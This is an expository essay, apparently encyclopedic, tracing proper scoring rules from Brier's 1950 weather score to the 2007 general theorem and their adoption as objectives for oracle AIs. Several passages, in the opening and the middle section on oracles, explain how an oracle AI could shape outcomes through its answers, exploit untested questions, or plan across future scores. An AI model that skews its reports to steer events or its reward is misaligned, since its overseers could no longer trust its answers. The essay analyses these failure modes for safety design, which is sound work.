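# How scoring rules from weather forecasting entered proposals for safe oracle AI

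## What scoring rules and oracle AIs are, and what honest answers depend on

A scoring rule is a formula that calculates a score or payment from a forecaster's stated probability and the actual outcome. Weather services use scoring rules to grade forecasts, economists use them to pay subjects in experiments, and forecasting websites use them to rank users. Most interest is in proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes. An oracle AI is a hypothetical AI, usually described as very capable, whose only action is to answer questions.

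Meteorologists and statisticians developed scoring rules from about 1950. In the 2010s, the rules were taken up by writers on AI safety, the field concerned with keeping powerful AI systems from doing harm. They hoped that rules under which weather forecasters did best by being honest might also make honesty the best strategy for a machine that knows far more than the people questioning it.

### Grading a probability

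Probability forecasts are hard to grade. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, that alone doesn't show she was wrong, because three in ten such days should stay dry. Checking only which outcome she thought more likely ignores most of the information in her forecast. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, notes that two forecasts can pick the same outcome but give it very different probabilities. Meteorologists grade forecasts by comparing them with what happened, which they call forecast verification. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), an influential review, credits atmospheric scientists with much of the method.

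One of the simplest scoring rules is the quadratic score, or Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If r is the probability of rain the forecaster states, and y is 1 when it rains and 0 when it does not, her loss is the squared difference, (r − y)², so lower is better. (Brier added up one such term for every possible outcome, which only doubles the score when there are two outcomes.) Some authors reverse the sign and treat the score as a reward to maximise. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, use losses. They admit that "loss function" would be a better name for such a rule, but think it is too late to change.

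Suppose the forecaster believes that the probability of rain is 0.7. If she says 0.7, she loses 0.09 when it rains and 0.49 when it doesn't. Weighted by her own probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, these give an expected loss of 0.21. If she says 0.9, she loses 0.01 when it rains and 0.81 when it doesn't, for an expected loss of 0.25. If she says 1, she loses nothing when it rains and 1 when it doesn't, for an expected loss of 0.30.

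To see that no report at all does better than 0.7, call her belief p and write out the expected loss of any report r:

L(r) = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Multiplying out the squares turns the middle expression into the last one. The term p(1 − p) does not contain r, so her report cannot change it. It is the 0.21 she expects to lose because she is unsure about the weather. She controls only (r − p)², the squared distance between what she says and what she believes, which is zero only at r = p. Saying 0.9 adds 0.2², or 0.04, to her expected loss. Healy reaches the same result in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on eliciting beliefs in experiments, by setting the derivative of the expected payoff to zero.

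Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if, whatever the forecaster believes, no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The algebra above shows that the quadratic loss is strictly proper. The zero-one score, one of Gneiting and Raftery's examples, is proper but allows ties. It gives the forecaster a point whenever the outcome she rated most likely happens. If she believes an outcome has a probability of 0.7, she expects 0.7 of a point whether she reports 0.7, 0.9 or 0.51, so the score gives her no incentive to choose the honest report over the other two. Many other rules are strictly proper, including the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. By 2007 statisticians had a general theorem that covers all strictly proper rules.

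A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to report what she believes, but it does not make her belief accurate. If she has misread her charts and believes the chance of rain is 0.7 on a day when rain is very unlikely, she still expects her best score from reporting 0.7. Nor does a proper rule guarantee that she looks at the charts at all. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, point out that the gain from being informed may be too small to justify the research, and that this gain varies greatly between proper rules.

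### A natural-looking rule that fails

One might suppose that any sensible penalty for being far from the truth would do the job. It doesn't. Drop the square, and let the loss be |r − y|, the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome. The expected loss is now

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r

which for p = 0.7 comes to 0.7 − 0.4r. That falls steadily as r rises, so the same forecaster, with the same belief, does best by saying that rain is certain.

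| Report, when she believes 0.7 | Expected squared loss | Expected absolute loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The two rules differ in how they score a small change in her forecast, such as from 0.7 to 0.71. Under the absolute loss, the change lowers her loss by 0.01 if it rains and raises it by 0.01 if it doesn't. Rain is more likely, so she makes the change, and she keeps raising her forecast for the same reason. Under the squared loss, increasing an error adds more to her loss the larger the error already is. The change lowers her loss by about 0.006 if it rains and raises it by about 0.014 if it doesn't. With a 70% chance of rain, these effects roughly cancel on average, so she gains nothing by moving from 0.7.

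*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on reasoning about uncertainty under constraints, presents the same mistake as a payment scheme. A meteorologist who reports a probability r of rain is paid r if it rains and 1 − r if it doesn't, so she reports 100% whenever her belief is above 50% and 0% whenever it is below. Healy's slides recommend the absolute loss, which this scheme uses, for eliciting the median of a quantity, but the median of something that equals 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise is 1, not 0.7. Forecasters call it hedging when someone reports something other than her belief to get a better score, so the meteorologist is hedging even though she sounds more certain than she is.

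### What the derivation takes for granted

The argument for the quadratic loss is one line of school algebra, and it is easy to miss how much that line assumes.

L(r) treats the belief p as fixed, whatever r the forecaster reports. This is the no-influence condition, under which the report does not change the probability of the outcome it describes. The condition is reasonable to assume for rain but not for bank runs, since a newspaper that prints a high probability of a run gives its readers a reason to withdraw their money. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and states explicitly that earlier work on these rules assumed such effects away. Once p depends on r, the expected loss becomes (r − p(r))² + p(r)(1 − p(r)). The forecaster can now shrink the second term, which she could not affect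 before, by moving p(r) towards 0 or 1, and she may accept some inaccuracy in the first term to do so.

The derivation also assumes that she minimises L(r) and nothing else. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, observes that standard models assume the expert cares only about the score, and gives a small-town exception. A mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain looks too likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall, and the local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor rents the hall at any forecast above 0.8, and the booking is worth 0.05 to the forecaster in the same units as the loss. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7, reporting just over 0.8 worsens the expected score by about 0.01 but wins the booking. The forecast has no effect on the rain, so the no-influence condition holds. The forecaster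 still lies because the no-stakes condition fails, which requires that the forecaster gain or lose nothing from the event except through the score.

A stake in the weather does not by itself give a forecaster a reason to misreport. If rain costs her a fixed sum whatever she says, that sum adds the same amount to the expected loss of every report, so it doesn't change which report is best. But this holds only if her utility, the value she puts on what she receives, is linear in the score, meaning that a point is worth the same to her whether she is rich or poor. A risk-averse farmer who would lose his harvest to rain can do better by overstating the chance of rain, because this raises his scoring payment if it rains, when he needs the money. In *Eliciting beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2013) studied such cases using theory and experiments, and found complex distortions in what people report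 when they have a financial stake in the event or can take a further action that offsets the risk.

Forecasters whose utility isn't linear in the payment can have reason to misreport even when they have no outside stake. Liu and Saona imagine an analyst who believes that a project will succeed with probability 0.75 and whose payment is 100 times one minus the quadratic loss. The honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 for certain. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will therefore tell the investor that the project has an even chance of success. So honest reporting requires linear utility as well as the absence of outside stakes. Experimenters can partly fix this, as Healy's slides explain, by paying people in percentage points of the chance of winning a fixed prize. It then no longer matters how people value larger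 and smaller sums of money, but they must still value the percentage points linearly.

Both terms of L(r) depend on somebody finding out whether it rained and computing the loss correctly, whatever the weather or the forecast. This testability condition fails if the forecaster can tamper with the rain gauge. Even without tampering, it fails when a company asks which of two products to launch, because nobody will learn how the other one would have sold. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, explain that a company invites manipulation if it collects forecasts for every option and then picks the most promising. Suppose an expert believes product A has a 50% chance of success and product B has a 10% chance. If she reports both honestly, the company launches A and her expected quadratic loss is 0.25. If she instead says that A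 has no chance, the company launches B, her honest forecast of 0.1 for B has an expected loss of only 0.09, and her false forecast for A is never tested.

Finally, L(r) is the loss from a single report. If today's report also affects tomorrow's loss, the forecaster should minimise the total, and r = p may not do that. For example, a racing tipster who is rewarded for how much each tip improves the public's guess may talk down a good horse on Monday so as to be rewarded for correcting the public on Saturday. The assumption of myopia rules this out. A myopic forecaster cares only about the score of the current answer, not about later scores or later states of the world. *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (Ban, Azar and Mansour, 2017) calls proper rules "myopically" incentive compatible, meaning that they ensure truthful reports only when the expert ignores future actions.

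In one example, an expert and a market both forecast the same number. Every signal about the number is too high or too low by the same amount, so averaging one of each gives the exact number. The expert receives one signal before the market receives its own and another afterwards, and she may make a forecast each time. If she truthfully announces her first signal, half the time the market's signal is off in the opposite direction, which reveals the number and leaves her nothing to add. If she conceals it, she keeps a 75% chance of announcing the exact number herself in her second forecast.

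In the same paper's main model, however, both sides keep receiving new information, and telling the truth is optimal. So an expert who looks ahead will not necessarily lie. If any of the other conditions fails, the theorem likewise no longer guarantees honesty, but the expert may still be honest for other reasons. The conditions are also separate. The newspaper's forecaster may care only about today's score and still prefer the forecast that starts the bank run.

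### Why an oracle looked like a natural client

The case for oracle AIs starts from the worry that a system much more intelligent than people could steer the future towards goals that its makers specified badly. An oracle is meant to limit this danger by doing nothing in the world except answer questions. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 article, examines this approach and finds that even an oracle would be hard to control. Its makers would also still have to decide what goal it should pursue when choosing its answers.

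A scoring rule gives an oracle AI an objective that can be written in one line. To apply the rule, the designers need only the answer and the eventual outcome. They do not need to know the true probability or follow the machine's reasoning, which helps when the answer draws on information they cannot check. (*AlphaBet* gives much the same reason for training language-model forecasters on such scores.) A machine also seemed free of the problems that spoil the rule for people, such as having a relative whose business depends on the forecast. If the designers make the expected score its whole objective, and the finished system really does have that objective, then its utility is linear in the score and it has no reason to retreat to 0.5 the way Liu and Saona's analyst did. Oesterheld and colleagues reason that because proper scoring rules have helped to get honest reports from experts, they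 could serve as an objective for oracle AIs. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, had already put a scoring rule into the reward of their counterfactual oracle, which earns a score only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer.

The remaining conditions are harder to take for granted. People consult an oracle to act on its answers, and Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that even a perfectly confined AI can affect the world through them. Some questions will be about plans that nobody carries out, which leaves no outcome to score the answer against. The theorem also assumes that the oracle cares only about the current question, though it will presumably go on to answer thousands. A weather office could mostly ignore these problems, since its forecasts did not change the rain and somebody read the gauge the next morning. When writers on AI applied the theorem to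 oracles, which of its conditions did they keep, and how long did they take to notice the ones they had left out?

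## From Brier's weather score to a general theory, 1950–2007

The US Weather Bureau graded its forecasters, who knew how the grading worked. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) thought this was doing harm, because forecasters could often predict a forecast's effect on their score more easily than they could predict the weather. A forecaster had either to ignore the grading or to let it determine his forecast, by "hedging" or "playing the system", in which case he might report something other than what he expected.

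Brier worked at the Bureau and published his three-page article in the *Monthly Weather Review*. Meteorologists had by then been arguing about how to verify forecasts for more than half a century. Brier wanted a verification scheme that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. He suspected that this was impossible in general, but he thought he had found one exception, when forecasters stated probabilities.

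In *Convexity and incentive design*, a set of lecture notes for economists, Border traces probability forecasting to W. E. Cooke, who began attaching rough probabilities to weather forecasts in Western Australia in 1905. The American E. B. Garriott objected that so many uncertainties would confuse even patient readers, and that the public insisted on short, unequivocal forecasts.

### Ten forecasts of rain

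Brier's score for a series of n forecasts is

P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

where fᵢⱼ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome j on occasion i, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. His example was a set of ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain, which scored 0.19. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another, and who said 30% every time, would have scored 1 − (0.3² + 0.7²), or 0.42. If past records had suggested 20% and he had said that every time, he would have scored 0.44. Brier regarded the difference of 0.02 as fair credit for noticing that the period was wetter than normal. The real forecasts did much better than either because they also went some way towards separating the wet occasions from the dry ones.

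Brier proved less about his score than his reputation suggests. He showed that P runs from 0 for perfect forecasting to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome every time, and that a forecaster who must give the same forecast on every occasion scores best by assigning each outcome its relative frequency over the period. He claimed, but did not prove, that the score encourages a forecaster to state unbiased probabilities whenever he cannot be certain. He appealed instead to experience, saying that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, would soon find he was "fooling nobody but himself".

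Border finds Brier's argument hard to follow, but the claim is true, and Brier had already done the algebra needed to prove it. His result about constant forecasts uses frequencies, which nobody knows until the period is over. If the forecaster's own probabilities replace the frequencies, the same calculation shows that he expects his best score from reporting those probabilities.

An honest forecast could still be inaccurate. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, but it fell only about half the time when forecasters gave it 80% or more. Members of the Bureau's short-range section tried the score for several months and criticised it at first. Brier thought some had misunderstood it and others were disillusioned to find how seldom they could forecast rain with any confidence.

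Brier's rain forecasts already met the no-influence and testability conditions, because a forecast does not affect whether it rains and the outcome can be observed. His score, P, is an average of separate terms for each forecast, so nothing a forecaster says on Monday can improve Tuesday's term. Brier worried that forecasters would care too much about the score, but he did not discuss forecasters who had other goals.

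### Good's fee for advisers

The British statistician I. J. Good took up the same problem in *Rational Decisions*, which he gave at a conference in Cambridge in 1951 and published the next year. He considered how to pay an adviser so that the adviser states honest probabilities, and proposed a fee that rises with the logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to whatever then happened.

Suppose the adviser believes that rain has probability p and reports r. The expected fee is

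p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r)

With natural logarithms, the slope of the adviser's expected score as r changes is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r). The first term is his expected gain per unit increase in r from the chance of rain, and the second is his expected loss from the chance that it stays dry. If he believes 0.7 and reports 0.7, both terms equal 1, so he has no reason to change his report. If he reports 0.9, the gain is about 0.78 and the loss is 3, so he should lower his report. The gain is larger whenever r is below p and the loss is larger whenever r is above it, so the honest report, r = p, is the unique best one.

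The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so with a fee in this form the adviser would pay the client. But as Border notes, a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper when it is multiplied by a positive number or a constant is added. If the fee is the base-2 logarithm plus 1, an adviser who says 50% earns nothing whatever happens, and one who believes the probability is 70% and says so expects to earn about 0.12.

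Good's fee has a direct meaning in information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. In the code that makes messages shortest on average, reporting an event of probability r takes about −log₂ r binary digits, or bits, so more probable events get shorter messages. An adviser who believes the chance of rain is 70% each day, and designs the code accordingly, expects to use an average of 0.88 bits a day over a long run. This number is the entropy of his forecast, and his expected score if he reports honestly is minus the entropy. If he designs the code as though the chance were 90%, he expects to use 1.10 bits a day. Misreporting the chance as 90% lowers his expected score by the same 0.22 bits, a difference statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

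When there are three or more possible outcomes, Brier's score depends partly on how the forecaster divided her probability among the outcomes that did not happen, while Good's logarithmic score depends only on the probability she gave to the one that did. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved in the 1960s that, among differentiable proper rules, only the logarithmic rule and rescaled versions of it have this feature. McCutcheon shows in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* that the result holds without assuming differentiability, and counts it in the rule's favour.

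Meteorologists have been less impressed by the logarithmic rule. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, a forecaster who expected 19 seems to deserve more credit than one who expected 5, but the rule gives them the same score if both assigned 20 degrees the same probability. It also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigned probability zero to something that then happens, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 2.

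Whether Brier or Good came first depends on what counts as having the idea. Border credits Good with proving that a strictly proper rule exists. Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea back at least to Good's paper. Two decades after Brier, the American statistician Leonard Savage called Brier's article the earliest known reference.

### De Finetti and the word "proper"

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that a probability is only a person's degree of belief, and that there is no true probability in the world for it to match. He used Brier's rule for a different purpose, to explain why people's beliefs should still obey the laws of probability. He argued that if they don't, some other set of numbers is certain to score better.

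Suppose someone gives rain 0.7 and no rain 0.5, which add up to 1.2. Under the quadratic rule, with one squared error for each number, she loses 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't. Take 0.1 off each number, so that they become 0.6 and 0.4 and add up to 1. Now she loses 0.32 if it rains and 0.72 if it doesn't. She is better off by 0.02 either way, so she need not know how likely rain is to see that her first pair was a mistake. (The argument does assume that changing the numbers leaves the weather alone.)

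D'Agostino (2010), in *Epistemic accuracy and subjective probability*, finds the choice of Brier's rule for this purpose somewhat arbitrary and looks for a better justification. De Finetti also saw practical uses, and in 1965 he wrote about grading tests so that students could get credit for partial knowledge, which amounts to asking them for probabilities instead of a single ticked answer.

The vocabulary came from meteorology. Gneiting and Raftery believe that Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy coined the term "proper" in their 1968 article *"Good" Probability Assessors*. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, by Jolliffe and Stephenson, cites the same article for the concept. It cites a 1967 note by Murphy and Edward Epstein for the definition of hedging, a word Brier had already used in quotation marks.

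Once the property had a name, people could ask whether a given formula had it without first assessing the forecasters' skill. Murphy and Winkler presented scoring rules to psychologists in 1970. The following year, Savage wrote that "proper scoring rules" was a common name for such procedures, alongside "admissible probability measurement procedures".

### A curve and its tangents

One construction produces every strictly proper scoring rule, including Brier's, which squares an error, and Good's, which takes a logarithm.

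Start with a function g that is strictly convex on the probabilities from 0 to 1. This means that its graph sags like a hanging chain, so that a straight line joining any two of its points passes above the graph in between. Write g′(r) for the slope of the graph at r. Then pay the forecaster

g(r) + (y − r)g′(r)

where r is her report and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, as before. (Armstrong later took over the construction for oracles. With o for the oracle's output and F for the outcome, it reads g(o) + (F − o)g′(o).) Any strictly convex g will do, and the result is always a strictly proper rule.

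We can see why by drawing the graph on paper, with probability running from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. When the forecaster reports r, we lay a ruler under the curve so that it touches at r. The ruler's height at the right edge is her payment if it rains, and its height at the left edge is her payment if it stays dry. If she believes the probability of rain is p, she expects to be paid the average of these two heights, weighted by p and 1 − p. Because the ruler is straight, that average is its height at p.

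Her report decides where the ruler touches the curve and therefore how it tilts. She wants it as high as possible at p. But the curve sags, so the ruler lies below it everywhere except at the point of contact. At p the ruler can never be higher than the curve, and it gets that high only if p is where they touch. So she should report p. In symbols,

g(r) + (p − r)g′(r) ≤ g(p)

with equality only when r = p.

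Brier's rule comes from the curve g(r) = r², whose slope at r is 2r. The payment is then

r² + 2r(y − r) = 2ry − r² = y² − (y − r)²

Since y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, so the score is the quadratic loss with its sign reversed, plus a bonus of 1 if it rains. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports it scores 0.91 if it rains and −0.49 if it doesn't. Her expected score is 0.49, the height of the curve at 0.7. If she reports 0.9 instead, her expected score is 0.45, the height of the ruler at 0.7. The lie lowers her expected score by 0.04, the same amount it added to her expected quadratic loss. The same recipe gives Good's rule if g(r) is r log r + (1 − r) log(1 − r).

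Gneiting and Raftery point out that a proper scoring rule stays proper when a term that depends only on the outcome is added. For their purposes, the versions with and without the bonus for rain are therefore interchangeable, but this holds only under the no-influence condition. With the bonus, a forecaster who could make it rain would score 1 for correctly predicting a certain downpour and 0 for correctly predicting a certain dry day, so she would want rain. Under Brier's own loss, a perfect forecast scores zero in either case, so she would have no preference.

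The height of the curve at p is what an honest forecaster with belief p expects to earn. Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2010), in *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions*, call this the value function of the rule. Suppose a forecaster whose belief is 0.7 can look at a satellite picture that is equally likely to move it to 0.5 or 0.9. Under g(r) = r², she expects to earn 0.49 if she doesn't look and 0.53, the average of 0.25 and 0.81, if she does. A sagging curve always rewards information in this way, and Fang and colleagues want to choose the curve to control the size of the reward. If a client sets the value function equal to what each report is worth to him, an expert will produce a report only when its value to the client exceeds the cost of producing it.

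### From McCarthy to Savage

The theorem also holds in the other direction, so every proper rule comes from some convex curve. Under any scoring rule, the expected payment for a fixed report is p times one number plus 1 − p times another, so it traces a straight line as the belief p varies. The upper edge of the lines for all the reports is convex, because an upper edge made of straight lines can only bend upwards. If the rule is proper, the line for report r must reach that edge at p = r, since nobody who believes r can expect a higher payment from any other report. The line is therefore a tangent to the edge at r, as in the construction with the ruler.

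Suppose a meteorologist who reports a probability r of rain is paid r if it rains and 1 − r if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 expects 0.58 from reporting 0.7, but 0.70, the height of the upper edge at that belief, from reporting 1. The scheme is therefore improper. The zero-one score, which pays a point when the outcome forecast as likelier happens, has the same V-shaped upper edge. It is proper because all reports above one half share a single line that reaches the edge, but this also means that those reports tie. The straight arms of the V make the curve convex but not strictly convex.

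John McCarthy stated the general result in 1956, in a two-page note called *Measures of the Value of Information*. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that Shannon had put the note in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. McCarthy's version covered any finite number of outcomes. With three outcomes, the curve becomes a bowl over a triangle of possible forecasts, and a flat sheet replaces the ruler. Border, who calls his own proof "surprisingly easy", says McCarthy gave none. Arlo Hendrickson and Robert Buehler published a full proof in 1971, and Waghmare and Ziegel credit them with extending the result to quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature.

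McCarthy and Good are better known today for their early work on machine intelligence. McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" at about the time he wrote the note. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design machines cleverer still, and *Good Thinking* (Good, 1983) collects his papers on both rational decisions and artificial intelligence. Nothing suggests, however, that scoring rules reached the designers of oracles through either of them.

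Savage's *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* made scoring rules part of the theory of subjective probability. Sono's (2006) Japanese commentary on its last section, *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, describes the article as the product of at least ten years of discussion with de Finetti. Savage died on November 1, 1971, and the article appeared that December.

Nine of the ten sections of Savage's paper are mathematical and develop the link between scoring rules and convex functions. Savage himself called his most general formula "figurative", and later authors had to make it rigorous. The tenth section discusses practical use, including events that go untested because of the expert's own advice. Savage also hoped that people would use the rules on themselves. He reported that those who had tried it generally felt that regular practice made them less vague about their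 own opinions and quicker to arrive at a number.

### Schervish's two-way decisions

The convex curve explains why a rule is proper but is little help in choosing between rules. Mark Schervish took another approach in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), building scoring rules out of simple decisions.

A farmer can protect her crop against rain at a cost of q, and will lose 1 if it rains on an unprotected crop. She should pay for protection when the probability of rain is above q, but she has to rely on a forecast, r. If r is below q and it rains, she loses 1 when she could have paid q, so the error costs her 1 − q. If r is above q and it stays dry, she has wasted q. Whatever the value of q, she is best served by a forecaster who reports the probability he believes.

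If many farmers, each with a different threshold q, rely on the same forecast, the forecaster can pay the total cost of their errors. If it rains, he pays 1 − q for each farmer whose threshold was r or higher. If it stays dry, he pays q for each farmer whose threshold was below r. An honest forecast minimizes the expected payment for each farmer, so it also minimizes the expected total, and the rule is proper. Schervish proved that, under technical conditions, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event has this form, and that the rules differ only in the number of farmers at each threshold.

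If the farmers are spread evenly, the total is proportional to r² on a dry day and to (1 − r)² on a wet one, which is Brier's rule. Good's rule comes from giving each threshold q a weight of 1/(q(1 − q)), which concentrates the farmers near the two ends, where forecasts of 1% and 2% lead to different decisions. The zero-one score puts all the farmers at one half. For smooth rules, the weight at each threshold is the second derivative of g, which measures how sharply the curve bends there. A rule is strictly proper when every interval of thresholds, however short, contains some farmers. If there were none between 0.6 and 0.7, a forecaster who believed 0.65 could say 0.62 or 0.68 without changing any farmer's decision.

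Schervish suggested that his theorem was more general than Savage's. Gneiting and Raftery disagreed and showed that a rigorous version of Savage's formula covers more scoring rules than Schervish's theorem.

### The general form of 2007

Gneiting and Raftery's own theorem, in the version of their review that appeared in 2007, removes the remaining restrictions on what a forecast can be about. The forecast P may be a probability distribution over almost anything, such as tomorrow's highest temperature or a whole map of rainfall. If ω is what happens, a proper rule has the form

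S(P, ω) = G(P) − ∫ G\*(P, ω) dP(ω) + G\*(P, ω)

where G is a convex function of the forecast and G\*(P, ·) plays the part of the slope at P. The formula looks forbidding, but it is the ruler again. G(P) is the height of the curve at the reported forecast, and the other two terms move along the tangent from there to what actually happened. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, provided that the expected scores are finite. The theorem allows one exception to the proviso, a score of minus infinity for a wrong forecast, which lets Good's rule in.

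They write the expected score of a forecaster who believes Q and reports P as S(P, Q) = ∫ S(P, ω) dQ(ω). This notation holds Q fixed when P changes, so the theorem depends on the no-influence condition just as much as the one-line algebra for rain does. Because the condition appears only in the notation, a reader who wants only the conclusion can easily miss it. Other authors state other conditions in words. Border says that the expert is assumed to care only about his expected score. Fang and colleagues say that they study only risk-neutral experts, for whom a point is always worth the same. They think this restriction loses almost nothing, because a designer who knows how an expert values money can adjust the payments to compensate.

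Even after the theorem, people used rules that were improper or easy to exploit. Meteorologists often turn a score into a skill score, which measures how far a forecaster improved on an unskilled reference, such as always giving the long-run frequency of rain. If the reference score is fixed in advance, this only changes the units. But in practice the reference often comes from the same days that the forecaster is being graded on. The grade is then no longer a sum of separate terms, and it is generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Murphy showed in 1973 that for the Brier score the gain from hedging shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. A 2004 article claimed that the Brier skill score is proper, but Gneiting and Raftery reject the claim, as do Jolliffe and Stephenson.

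Jolliffe and Stephenson also found that no strictly proper rule can be "equitable" if it averages scores over separate forecasts. Some meteorologists wanted equitable scores, meaning that all forecasters who never change their forecast should expect the same score, since none of them shows any skill. But where it rains on 30% of days, a strictly proper rule must give a better average to someone who always says 30% than to someone who always says 20%, which Brier had counted as a merit.

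The Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge, a machine-learning contest in Southampton in 2005, had a different problem. Contestants gave probability densities for numerical quantities and received the logarithm of the density at the true value. Unlike a probability, a density can be arbitrarily high over a narrow enough range. The quantities took only discrete values, so contestants could raise their scores by placing very tall, thin spikes on those values. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper for densities, but the proof assumes that the quantity varies continuously. Gneiting and Raftery note that this problem is avoided if contestants give probabilities for the possible values themselves, or if the rule scores the stated probability that the quantity falls below each threshold.

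### What a small lie costs

Strict propriety does not settle how much a lie costs. Multiply all the payments by a thousandth and the rule is still strictly proper, though hardly anyone would bother to respond to it. The cost of reporting r while believing p is the gap at p between the curve and the ruler:

g(p) − g(r) − (p − r)g′(r)

Gneiting and Raftery call this the divergence. If the curve g is smooth and the lie is small, the divergence is roughly ½g″(p)(r − p)², so it depends on how sharply the curve bends near p. Strict convexity requires the curve to bend but doesn't specify how sharply.

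| Belief | Report | Cost under the quadratic rule | Cost under the logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0001 | 0.0077 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0100 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0081 | 0.144 |

The penalties in the last column use natural logarithms. The quadratic rule adds the same expected penalty for an error of one percentage point wherever it occurs. The logarithmic rule adds about 38 times as much for reporting 1.1% instead of 0.1% as for reporting 51% instead of 50%. It can even assign a larger expected penalty to a report that is closer to the forecaster's belief. For someone who believes 0.1, the added penalty is about four times as large for reporting 0.01 as for reporting 0.2, although 0.01 is slightly closer. Fang and colleagues mention a narrower class of "effective" rules, introduced by Friedman in 1983, under which a report closer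 to the forecaster's belief, by some fixed measure of distance, always has a higher expected score. Savage had shown that for a yes-or-no event only the quadratic rule and its rescaled versions are symmetric, so that believing p and reporting q adds the same expected penalty as believing q and reporting p.

The size of the penalty matters a great deal unless the forecaster cares only about her score, in which case any expected loss is enough to deter a lie. Suppose an outside party pays her b for each unit by which she raises her forecast r above her true belief p. Under the quadratic rule, she then maximises b(r − p) − (r − p)², so her best report is too high by b/2. If b is 0.02 and she believes 0.70, she reports 0.71, which earns her 0.0002 and costs her 0.0001. Making the scoring payments k times larger cuts the lie to b/(2k), but never to zero. Any smooth strictly proper rule has the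 same weakness, at least for beliefs strictly between 0 and 1, because close to the honest report the gain grows in proportion to the lie and the penalty only with its square.

Larger payments work better against a bribe that is paid only if the forecast crosses a threshold. In Boutilier's banquet hall example, a forecaster who raises a forecast from 0.7 to just above 0.8 gains 0.05 and loses about 0.01 in expected payment, so payments a little over five times as large would stop the lie. But if the forecaster's honest belief is 0.79, the lie loses only about 0.0001, and the payments would have to be 500 times as large.

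## What the forecasting literature knew about its own conditions, 1954–2012

Larger payments can deter some lies, but they don't help when the forecast changes the event or when nobody will learn whether the forecast was right. Economists took up the first problem in 1954, two years after Good published his proposed fee for advisers, and Savage described the second in 1971. By 2012 every condition that honest forecasting depends on had been published, though usually in a paper that assumed most of the others.

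### Predictions that people react to

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton drew attention to self-fulfilling prophecies, predictions that come true because people believe them. Two papers from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon, argued that it is possible to publish a correct prediction about people even if they react to it. They looked for a fixed point, a prediction that is still accurate after people have heard it and acted on it (Palacio-Vera 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*).

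Simon wrote about election polls. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some voters like to help the underdog, so she loses half a point for every point by which a published forecast puts her above 50%. If a pollster publishes 60%, she wins 55%. If he publishes 55%, she wins 57.5%. But if he publishes 56⅔%, she loses 3⅓ points and wins exactly 56⅔%.

Such a number exists under weak assumptions. Let P be the published share and R(P) the share she then wins, both between 0 and 1, and compare the graph of R with the diagonal line R(P) = P. The graph starts on or above the diagonal, because nobody wins less than 0% of the vote, and ends on or below it, because nobody wins more than 100%. If the graph has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the published share equals the share she wins. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends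 the argument to several quantities at once, such as the shares of five candidates. Grunberg and Modigliani applied the argument to the price of a commodity, which depends on what suppliers expect and therefore on what forecasters tell them. They concluded that the main difficulty in public prediction was predicting correctly in private.

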